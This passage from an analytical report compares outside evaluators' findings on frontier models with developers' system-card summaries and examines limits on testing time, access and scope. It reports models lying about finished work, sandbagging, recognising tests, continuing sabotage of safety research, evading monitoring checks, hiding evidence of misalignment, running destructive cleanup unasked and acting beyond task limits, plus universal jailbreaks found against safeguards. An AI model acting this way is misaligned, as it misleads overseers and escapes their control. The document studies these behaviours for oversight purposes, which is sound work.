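Apollo Research's own account is much shorter than the one in Anthropic's system card. Its web page *Scheming research* lists sixteen evaluations for system cards, with a sentence or two on the findings of each. For Claude Opus 4, Apollo writes that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The entry omits Apollo's most serious recommendation, its advice against release, which Anthropic's card includes. There may have been no room for it, and Apollo has not said whether its contract would have let it publish the advice independently.

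Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the advice as well as the deception. It could have left the advice out, and outsiders would probably not have noticed. But the advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not release, so disclosing it hurt Anthropic less than disclosing the same advice about the finished model would have. Apollo lists a test of only the early snapshot, so readers who wanted to know whether the advice still applied to the released model had to rely mainly on Anthropic.

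For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested snapshots for signs of misalignment. AISI varied key features of its test scenarios to learn which affected the model's behavior. According to the Future of Life Institute, the two organizations sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce the results, compared them with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final model, and published its own summary.

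The advantage of this procedure is that the developer can check whether the released model behaves like the snapshot, which an evaluator with only the snapshot cannot do. The drawback is that the developer also interprets the comparison. If Anthropic fails to reproduce a worrying result on the final model, training may have fixed the problem, or Anthropic may have run the test differently. An evaluator with its own report could argue that the test was different.

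Apollo confirms the main result. Its entry lists evidence that the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot strategically underperformed and evidence of strong evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognized tests as tests. Readers can therefore check that Anthropic did not invent or reverse the finding, but the entry gives no rates, so they cannot use it to check how serious the problem was.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

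Google DeepMind told the public that outside organizations had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them. The Future of Life Institute reports that the testers included civil society groups and companies, and that they covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, societal risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind paid them for their time. The testers chose their own methods, from manual probing to automated tests, and gave Google DeepMind their analyses and raw data. Google DeepMind's staff then rated the severity of the harms and wrote up the results.

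Having one team do the ratings can make sense, because one tester may call a result "severe" while another calls a similar result "moderate", and a shared scale makes the two comparable. Some testers may also prefer to stay anonymous. But that team doesn't have to belong to the developer, and the rating is often the part of a finding most open to dispute.

Leaving outside testers unnamed also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Anthropic had misdescribed Apollo's findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a journalist could have asked Apollo, and Apollo could have objected in public. A tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro could not publicly object without revealing that it was a tester, which its contract might forbid. Google DeepMind named outside testers for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it evidently does not consider anonymity essential.

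### METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report and OpenAI's summary

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a direct comparison, because METR published a report and OpenAI summarized it in one paragraph of the system card.

| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of cheating | Higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same setup | "Unusually high" |
| Time horizon | Three estimates, from 11.3 hours to more than 270 | No figures |
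| Reliability of the measurement | Not robust | Not robust |
| Examples of cheating | Two | None |
| Causes of cheating | The model's tendencies, but also the prompts and the wording of tasks | Possibly better instruction following and training for persistence |
| Full automation of AI research | The model would not enable it | The model would not enable it |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement | Not met | Not mentioned |
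| Concealment | Attempts to have another instance hide evidence of misalignment | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's safety practices | Praise for monitoring, for sharing incidents and for not training against the chain of thought | Not mentioned |
| Future models | Less visible misbehavior could be a worse sign | Not mentioned |
| Independence | OpenAI had to approve the report and could have blocked some conclusions | Not mentioned |

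OpenAI kept METR's main conclusion and its warning that the measurement was unreliable. Not all of the omissions favor OpenAI. It left out METR's praise and the point that prompts can affect the rate of cheating, which would have made the model look a little better. Brevity probably explains most of the differences. OpenAI also described the model's misbehavior in detail elsewhere in the card. In one internal incident, GPT-5.6 Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

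A more important difference is the evidence given for METR's conclusion. OpenAI wrote that METR had considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting" and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based that judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and used the incident reports to discuss alignment. OpenAI's version mentions the incidents only as support for a reassuring conclusion about capabilities.

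The placement of the summary could also easily mislead readers into thinking that METR had endorsed OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6. The summary closes the part of the card in which OpenAI argues that the model does not reach even the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI defined High as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. METR ruled out only the more extreme Critical threshold, so its finding is consistent with OpenAI's rating but does not establish it.

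The missing time horizons are harder to defend, given what OpenAI had recommended a month earlier. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI praised METR's handling of an earlier model, GPT-5.4. METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the tests, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI wrote that an estimate is much more useful when readers can see which successes the evaluator disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision. The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that its result depended on that decision far more than GPT-5.4's did.

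OpenAI could answer that its playbook was about evaluators' reports, not summaries of them, and that people might quote the 270-hour figure without the caveats. It also linked to METR's report, where readers could find the numbers. That answer is good enough for METR's work, but it would not help readers if the summary were the only public account.

### SecureBio's two reports

OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 is much closer to the original. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints between April 2 and April 9, 2026. OpenAI reproduced much of SecureBio's summary almost word for word. It kept the warning that SecureBio had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards, and the conclusion that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

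The differences are in the passages about refusals:

- SecureBio reported that users could weaken the model's refusals by changing how they phrased a request. OpenAI's account does not include this.
- SecureBio called the model's habit of redirecting risky questions "consistent with previous leading OAI models such as GPT-5.4". In OpenAI's account, the new checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than the previous leading OpenAI model.
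- SecureBio found that the model sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied part of the answer anyway. In one planning task, it made a refusal statement in every run but often went on to propose an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. OpenAI mentions a high refusal rate on these tasks, but not the partial answers.

SecureBio's measurements do not support the claim about stronger guardrails. On its refusal benchmark, the later checkpoint refused harmful prompts less often than GPT-5.4. The comparison was unfair because the GPT-5.4 figure included safety filters that were switched off for the later checkpoint, and SecureBio drew no firm conclusion from it. Its experts also found the two models hard to compare directly in conversation because their guardrails differed.

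Neither organization has explained the discrepancy. OpenAI may have rewritten the sentence in its own favor. But the two texts are so similar elsewhere that they probably come from the same draft, and SecureBio may have revised its judgment after OpenAI finished the card. OpenAI says it lets evaluators check its summaries before release, so SecureBio may well have seen the sentence. A person who read only the card would think that the guardrails had improved, but SecureBio's report does not give that impression.

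OpenAI also disclosed in the card that the checkpoints differed slightly from the released model and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

The most important difference for GPT-5.6 Sol is its refusal rate on high-risk biology questions. SecureBio tested the model after OpenAI had released it to a limited group. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of harmless biology questions correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90%.

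OpenAI's card does not include the 66% figure from SecureBio's refusal test. Its section on SecureBio covers what the model can do in biology with the filters disabled. In a separate section, OpenAI reports its own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to about 94% of the most severe biology prompts. Both results could be correct, since the two organizations used different prompts and scoring. SecureBio ran its test after the limited release, which may explain the omission, but OpenAI added other material to the card as late as August 3.

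### When the card contains more than the evaluator's account

Apollo Research has sometimes published its own analysis alongside a system card. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3 but would still submit falsified measurements to auditors and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools.

For GPT-5.5, the entry on Apollo Research's list is reassuring and has no figures. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models it tested. OpenAI published the same conclusion in its card, along with several less comfortable results:

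- On an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the work in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.
- Its average score on tests of sabotage ability was 0.67, and the best earlier checkpoint scored 0.61. It beat the human baseline on every hard sabotage task for which Apollo had one.
- It did not underperform when Apollo gave it a reason to, but on one such test it showed signs of recognizing an alignment evaluation in 52% of samples.

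The last result weakens the good news, because a model that knows it is being tested for sandbagging may perform well for that reason. OpenAI made this point in its playbook, so it was not trying to hide the problem. In this case, the playbook is the better source for judging the risk.

OpenAI's account is still a poor substitute for a report by Apollo, because readers cannot tell how Apollo produced the numbers. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported that 22.1% of the model's samples showed awareness of an alignment evaluation. In the GPT-5.6 card, it reported a rate of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with 43% for "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint". Apollo may have used a different checkpoint, set of tests or scoring rule. The awareness that the model put into words fell by more than half if 43% is the right comparison, but by about a quarter if 22.1% is. OpenAI included Apollo's caveat that the awareness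 might only have become less visible, but did not explain why the GPT-5.5 figure had changed.

In its list, Apollo reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed up to that time, but gives no figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo says that it declined to provide any formal assessment. Without that entry, someone who read only the list could not have told whether a test had ended without a conclusion or had never taken place.

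### Outside findings in the newest system cards

The GPT-5.6 card contains some of the most critical outside findings that a developer has published. AISI and OpenAI ran several rounds of testing on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks, attack methods that work across many forbidden requests. It often developed one within hours. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, and discloses that AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

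These findings appear deep inside a long card, and many readers will stop at the introduction. There, OpenAI lists the six most important things to know about the models' safety. It calls the safeguards its most robust yet and mentions that outside testers looked for gaps, but not that AISI found a universal jailbreak every time it tried. OpenAI disclosed the criticism in full but still controlled how prominent it was.

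AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed case of the model starting sabotage unprompted. In tests where sabotage was already under way, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning without telling the user. In a separate test with impossible goals, the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it anticipated. This supports METR's concern that models may learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI had left that concern out of its summary of METR's report.

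No separate AISI report on these alignment tests of GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be public, so readers have only OpenAI's wording. The same seems true of some outside findings on its successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that Astra sometimes took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on a software supply chain, even when the limits were explicit. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in Astra's model card that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

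In these examples, evaluators of biological and hacking abilities publish separately more often than evaluators of alignment do, though METR is an exception. One possible reason is that alignment tests rely heavily on the raw chain of thought, which developers treat as confidential. Another is that a published test may end up in training data and stop working.

When an evaluator does publish separately, it can reveal how much a score depends on the way the test was run. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark asks models to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol appear both in OpenAI's card and in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where it uses the older model for comparison:

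| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's card | GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's later report | GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11% | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's later score on the hard challenges is more than three times its earlier one, probably because Irregular changed the set of challenges, the software that runs the model or the computing power it allowed. There is no sign that OpenAI misreported the first result, and the card includes the number of challenges behind each percentage. But someone who compared Astra's score with the one in the card would conclude that the success rate on hard challenges had risen almost eightfold, when by Irregular's own comparison it slightly more than doubled.

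### What the UK institute publishes itself

AISI publishes its own reports on some of the models it tests before release, especially on cybersecurity. For GPT-5.5, readers can compare its account with OpenAI's on a point awkward for the company. AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI then changed its safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI said a configuration issue had prevented it from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's system card also disclosed this and added that the issue was in the version AISI had received. The agreement between the two accounts makes both more credible.

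On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks. Both models compromised Zero Energy without help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI said that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was actively defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical in cybersecurity.

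A developer could easily leave a detail like the setup error out of a short summary. The error makes the result somewhat less impressive, and it reflects badly on AISI rather than on OpenAI. Because AISI wrote its own report, it could put the caveat next to the headline result. AISI's conclusion agreed with OpenAI's own rating, so the report does not show what would happen if AISI thought that a developer had rated a model too low.

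AISI does not publish all of its findings. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it refers to internal evaluations from 2025 in which open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. The public can learn something about the industry from a combined figure like this, but not how a particular model performed.

### What the US government has released

Much less is public about testing by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 summarizes CAISI's findings in only a few sentences, without scores. In biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the government to test whether the model could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in these capabilities over a helpful-only version of GPT-5. In cybersecurity, it found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on two sets of tests, and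 its specialists saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3 Codex.

In the same card, OpenAI gave AISI's results in much more detail. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 points) of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks within five attempts and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten tries. It is unclear whether OpenAI or CAISI decided to leave out comparable numbers for the American tests. By OpenAI's account, both institutes have kept some findings private, and secrecy is understandable when the scenarios concern national security.

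A system card contains only the findings that a developer could and did publish, so it may omit some of what an outside evaluator found. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the British institute, and none from CAISI. It takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work. AISI may be better, but CAISI would look less effective than it is if it reports its most serious findings confidentially.

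The public description of CAISI's agreements leaves unclear whether it will publish its findings. When its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it said it would get access to major new models before and after release. It also planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. It did not commit in the announcement to publishing results, but it did publish some that year, in joint reports with its British counterpart, AISI, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI and AISI also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, but sharing results with each other does not make them public.

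The US government has since become more involved in release decisions. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework operates.

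OpenAI said that it had previewed the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for the US government and that, at the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. The GPT-5.5 system card had a section on CAISI's findings, but the GPT-5.6 card does not. CAISI may have found nothing notable, it may have asked OpenAI not to publish what it found, or the government may have made its request without a CAISI evaluation. Outsiders don't know what evidence the government had when it made the request.

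## Limits on testing time, access and scope

An evaluator can report only what it had the means to find, so limits on time, model access, background information and questions, set before testing begins, can shape a report's conclusions even if the developer never edits the draft. For example, an evaluator that has three days to test a model's hacking skills, and isn't told which tools bring out the model's best work, may miss a dangerous ability and honestly report that it found none. The developer can then publish that finding in full.

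Tight limits can cause an evaluator to miss a real danger (a false negative) or to overstate one because it had no time to check a surprising result (a false positive). METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, for instance, was about twice its final one. Developers can therefore also benefit from thorough tests.

### Access levels

People often speak of an evaluator's "access" as if it were one thing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They describe three depths of model access:

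- Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. The developer may also provide earlier checkpoints or a helpful-only version, or let the evaluator switch off safety filters.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token, or fine-tune the model on data of its own.
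- White-box access gives a full view of the internals, including activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model toward any objective it chooses.

They combine these with different amounts of information and time into three access levels:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
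| Information | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the company's assertions about its own tests, but with details of safeguards | Substantial, such as detailed test methods and tool settings | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Large jumps when the release decision depends on the results |

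The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide Level 2 access. They found no case of an outside evaluator testing a closed model with white-box access, but they relied on public information, so some private arrangements may go further.

### Too little time

Measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, although the runs themselves should take about a day. METR first connects to the model, learns how it behaves, and adjusts its agent software on a small set of practice tasks. It then launches about 1,000 runs on a larger set, and often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Reviewers then check suspicious successes for cheating.

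Evaluators cannot make such a measurement in a few days. In two or three weeks they can make it once, with little time to follow up anything odd. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

Short testing periods weaken reassuring findings more than alarming ones. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert work, and that one success proved the weakness. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous tendency takes many runs. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all show no misbehavior is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that misbehaves once in 100 runs, 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing the problem and 300 runs have a 5% chance. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 300 runs have a 74% chance of missing it.

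The number of runs an evaluator can complete depends on the length of the testing window and how fast the evaluator may query the model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that their outside evaluators faced caps, though higher ones than ordinary customers did. More runs help only if the test is good. Ten thousand runs of a scenario that the model recognizes as artificial may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

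### Known testing windows

In 2025 and again in 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. Anthropic gave no duration in either year. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for how long evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one passage they say that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week, and in another that evaluators had one week.

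| Model | Longest known access before release | Deepest access reported in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Three to five weeks | Safety filters off |
| Grok 4 (2025) | More than five weeks | Helpful-only model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | A week or less | No answer |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only model |
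| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Two to three weeks | Safety filters off |
| Muse Spark (2026) | No answer | Helpful-only model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | No answer | No answer |

The companies' figures are maximums, so many evaluators had less time. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 for about a week. Three weeks is only 15 business days, so neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave any evaluator the 20 days of Access Level 1 in 2026.

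xAI's answer is the most generous and the hardest to check, because the company did not name its evaluators. It also conflicts with the conclusion of Charnock and colleagues that no frontier developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. They may not have known of the answer, or may not have counted it.

Google DeepMind's longest window became shorter between the two surveys, though not necessarily because its policy changed. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it regarded Gemini 3.0 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, as its latest new flagship under its safety framework, so it may have considered a shorter test sufficient for an update.

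Press reports in 2025 said that OpenAI had shortened safety testing before its launches. According to OpenAI, the longest testing period for outside evaluators has since stayed in the same range, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The main change is that some outside work no longer has to be finished in the weeks before a launch. OpenAI says that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because the two organizations had already begun a longer pilot, which assesses the risks of automated AI research and loss of control at regular intervals. Apollo Research's embedded team will spend four months at OpenAI.

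Tests tied to a launch can still be very short. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz inferred that AISI had only ten hours of manual testing with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Earlier in the review, Mowshowitz recalled criticizing OpenAI for rushed evaluations and extended the complaint to Anthropic, which was by then releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers "only days".

### A weaker model than the public gets

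An evaluator with plenty of time can still reach the wrong conclusion if it tests the wrong version of a model. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published its time horizon on May 8, with the label "early". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that an early internal checkpoint was much weaker than the April version, which Anthropic gave to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding software flaws.

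METR may have tested that same early checkpoint, though neither organization has confirmed it. If it did, its result was accurate for the version it tested but probably too low for the one Anthropic's partners were using. Readers can tell from the label that the result may be too low, but not by how much. METR also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a limit that testing a newer checkpoint would not have removed.

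Black-box testing also limits an evaluator to the behavior its prompts bring out. If a model refuses to design a weapon, the evaluator needs a helpful-only version to learn whether the model could do it. Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that even a helpful-only version does not show. Some models might also have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behavior. An evaluator is unlikely to guess the trigger, however much time it has for testing, but might find signs of it in the model's activations.

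No company in either survey reported letting outsiders fine-tune its model or see its internals, although the questionnaire offered both options. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier projects in which companies did let outside researchers fine-tune models or see log-probabilities.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without sampling it hundreds of times. But evaluators usually need more time to make use of fine-tuning or activations, so three days of deep access may not help them much.

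### Missing background information

An evaluator without background information can measure a model correctly but misread the result. A model might fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) forbids an answer. An evaluator that hasn't seen the system prompt could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

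Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a piece of code for AI chips, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. This was more than twice its result with the standard setup, according to the system card passage quoted by Mowshowitz, so the standard result must have been below about 214-fold. Anthropic's threshold for 40 hours of expert work was 300-fold, so an outside evaluator that knew only the standard setup would have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

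Charnock and colleagues list three other kinds of useful information, on training data, safeguards and the developer's own tests. A developer can share each in more or less detail. For its own tests, it might provide full transcripts or only answer a yes-or-no question. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was worth having because a false one would be a serious matter, but METR could not use it to find a flaw in OpenAI's tests or to learn whether both organizations had made the same mistake.

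For AISI's work on GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' chains of thought. OpenAI says this allowed AISI to run more rigorous stress tests and find potential vulnerabilities more easily. An attacker would not normally have such details, so AISI's success may overstate how quickly an outsider could break the safeguards. It is still a better guide to their strength than a failed attack by someone without that information.

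### Questions outside the agreed scope

An evaluation can entirely miss dangers outside its scope. The scope is usually defined by subject, though it can include a deadline, as with the 14-day rule for METR's gpt-oss recommendations. The Future of Life Institute lists only one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, AISI, which examined cybersecurity and alignment. A reader who learns that outsiders tested the model could easily assume that they also covered biological weapons.

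Some gaps in testing come from the evaluator rather than the developer. Outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 on hacking, biology and scheming, but METR chose not to evaluate it directly, so there was no METR test of automated AI research at launch. METR says its list of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models, because its capacity is limited and it also chooses models to answer its own research questions.

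Outside tests can also end too late to inform some decisions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished evaluating GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only after the company had deployed the models broadly among its staff. Their complete results could inform the public release but not the decision to let employees use the models. That internal decision may matter more for risks such as a model sabotaging research inside the company. Meta says that outside tests of Muse Spark ended before broad internal use.

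A developer influences an evaluation more directly by removing one particular question after work has begun than by setting a short testing window, which restricts every question to some extent. Anthropic did this when it removed METR's planned check of Anthropic's computing power, though it may have had a practical reason.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of a test limited by time is Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. To detect scheming, Apollo needs to know how a model behaves when it believes its actions have real consequences, but Opus 4.6 often said that it was being tested. According to Mowshowitz's account of the system card, Apollo reported that it did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment given the model's high evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz notes that the card does not specify how long Apollo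 had.

AISI had three working days with an early snapshot, which Mowshowitz considers enough only for limited automated tests. It still found that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than Opus 4.5 to sabotage safety research. Opus 4.6 also mentioned less often that it was being tested, but was better at recognizing a test when AISI asked. This doesn't contradict Apollo's observation, since Apollo used different scenarios and Opus 4.5 may have talked about tests even more.

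If a model remarks that a scenario looks like a test and then behaves well, the good behavior is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. Repeating the scenario for another month would not make that evidence much stronger. Apollo would have had to build scenarios that the model did not recognize as tests, or find out how much recognizing a test changed the model's behavior. A longer testing window would have helped by giving Apollo time to develop those experiments.

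Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said it was becoming harder to distinguish a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one "merely responding to the test". Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, thought the problem was less alarming. He said evaluations share recognizable language and components, which a capable model will naturally notice. If he is right, evaluators mainly need better tests, but they would still have to build them and couldn't adapt them to a new model until they had access to it.

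Anthropic could investigate the same problem with tools that require more than black-box access. The Opus 4.6 system card describes training a copy of the model to put the model's activations into words. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, this method found very high rates of evaluation awareness, including in many runs where the model never mentioned a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, the model almost stopped talking about tests. Its unspoken awareness also fell but remained fairly common.

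In Anthropic's broader behavioral audits, suppressing one of these patterns made the model moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 might assist with misuse somewhat more often in realistic use than it did in the ordinary tests. It also offered a less worrying explanation, that noticing a possible test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. An evaluator that can read only a model's words cannot run this experiment, and there is no public sign that Apollo had the access to try it.

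Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, criticizes the system card for presenting the missing result as a minor procedural matter when it should have been a warning. The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic had other evidence and disclosed what happened, but an inconclusive test had the same practical effect on the launch as a clean one. By declining to give an assessment, Apollo at least prevented anyone from presenting a few untroubling runs as reassurance.

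### Practical limits and control over conclusions

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. The best-supported reason is that the final checkpoint often arrives late, which also affects their own staff. Some of Anthropic's biological tests of Opus 4.6, including expert red-teaming, took so long that the company ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It then used automated tests to check that the snapshot's dangerous capabilities were comparable to those of the released model.

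Outside evaluators could do the same, starting slow tests on an early checkpoint and running quick comparisons on the final one. This is risky if the model changes a lot late in training, as Mythos Preview apparently did. Anthropic's comparison was also of capabilities, and a model's tendency to deceive might change even if its capabilities don't. Even so, a late final checkpoint doesn't fully explain a three-day testing window. OpenAI employees were already using GPT-5.5 widely before the outside tests ended, so the company may have had a version it could have shared sooner.

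Launch dates are a weaker reason for limiting testing time, because the developer chooses them. Delaying a launch does have drawbacks. If a company releases a model every month or two, a 20-business-day testing window would take up between half and nearly all of the time between releases, and employees would have to support the evaluators throughout. The evaluators might also lack the staff to keep up. But if a developer knows that a standard METR measurement takes one to two weeks and allows less time, it has in effect decided to launch without one.

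Security is a better reason to limit how deep evaluators' access goes than how long it lasts. Charnock and colleagues describe how log-probabilities could be used to work out a model's size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model, and an honest one that works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Shortening the testing period adds little protection, since an evaluator who could copy a secret in three weeks could probably do so in three days.

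There is no public evidence that a developer has chosen a testing window or access level to avoid a particular finding, but such limits can bias what the public learns even if nobody intends it. Quick tests tend to catch obvious problems, which the developer has probably already found. Outsiders are most likely to find something new with slow tests, which don't fit in a short window. As a result, the public record makes the models look better than they are.

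A limit on testing is more plausibly practical if the developer works under it too, as Anthropic did with its slow tests, and gives evaluators more time when they can explain why they need it. The limit works more like control over evaluators' conclusions if the developer could easily relax it, declines to, and then cites the absence of bad findings as evidence of safety. Outsiders can seldom tell which is the case, because they rarely learn what an evaluator asked for and did not get.

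## Where review becomes editorial control

Evaluators and developers do not use the term "editorial control" consistently. METR said the companies in the Frontier Risk Report had none, although each could remove any non-public information about itself. Eleven days earlier, in its updated review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR had applied the same term to Anthropic's power to redact sensitive information. Here the term is used more narrowly to mean power over a report's conclusions, emphasis or omissions beyond what is needed to protect secrets and correct facts. Someone still has to decide what counts as a secret or a fact. Finance and medicine have faced this problem for decades and have written down how they handle it.

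### Stock analysts

Analysts at brokerage firms publish reports advising investors whether to buy a company's shares. The company knows the facts better than the analyst does, but it also badly wants a good rating. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its rule *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, last amended in August 2019, requires them to prohibit a company from reviewing a draft report about itself "for purposes other than verification of facts".

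The analyst may send the company sections of the draft, but not the summary, rating or price target. The firm's legal or compliance staff must receive the complete draft first. If the analyst later wants to change the rating or price target, they must justify the change in writing and get written authorization from legal or compliance. The firm keeps the drafts and the final version for three years. So if a "sell" becomes a "hold" after the company has read part of the report, someone other than the analyst has approved the change, and an investigator can compare the versions.

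The rule is stricter toward the firm's own investment bankers, who earn fees from the companies that analysts write about. An earlier rule, FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, put much the same limits on companies. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* explains that the earlier rule also let bankers check facts in drafts, and that the current rule ended that exception. Companies may still check facts, presumably because nobody else knows them as well. By that reasoning, a developer's engineers have a better claim than its communications team to read an evaluator's draft, but it was the communications team that had to approve METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post.

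Some of the rule's other provisions address problems that also arise in AI testing:

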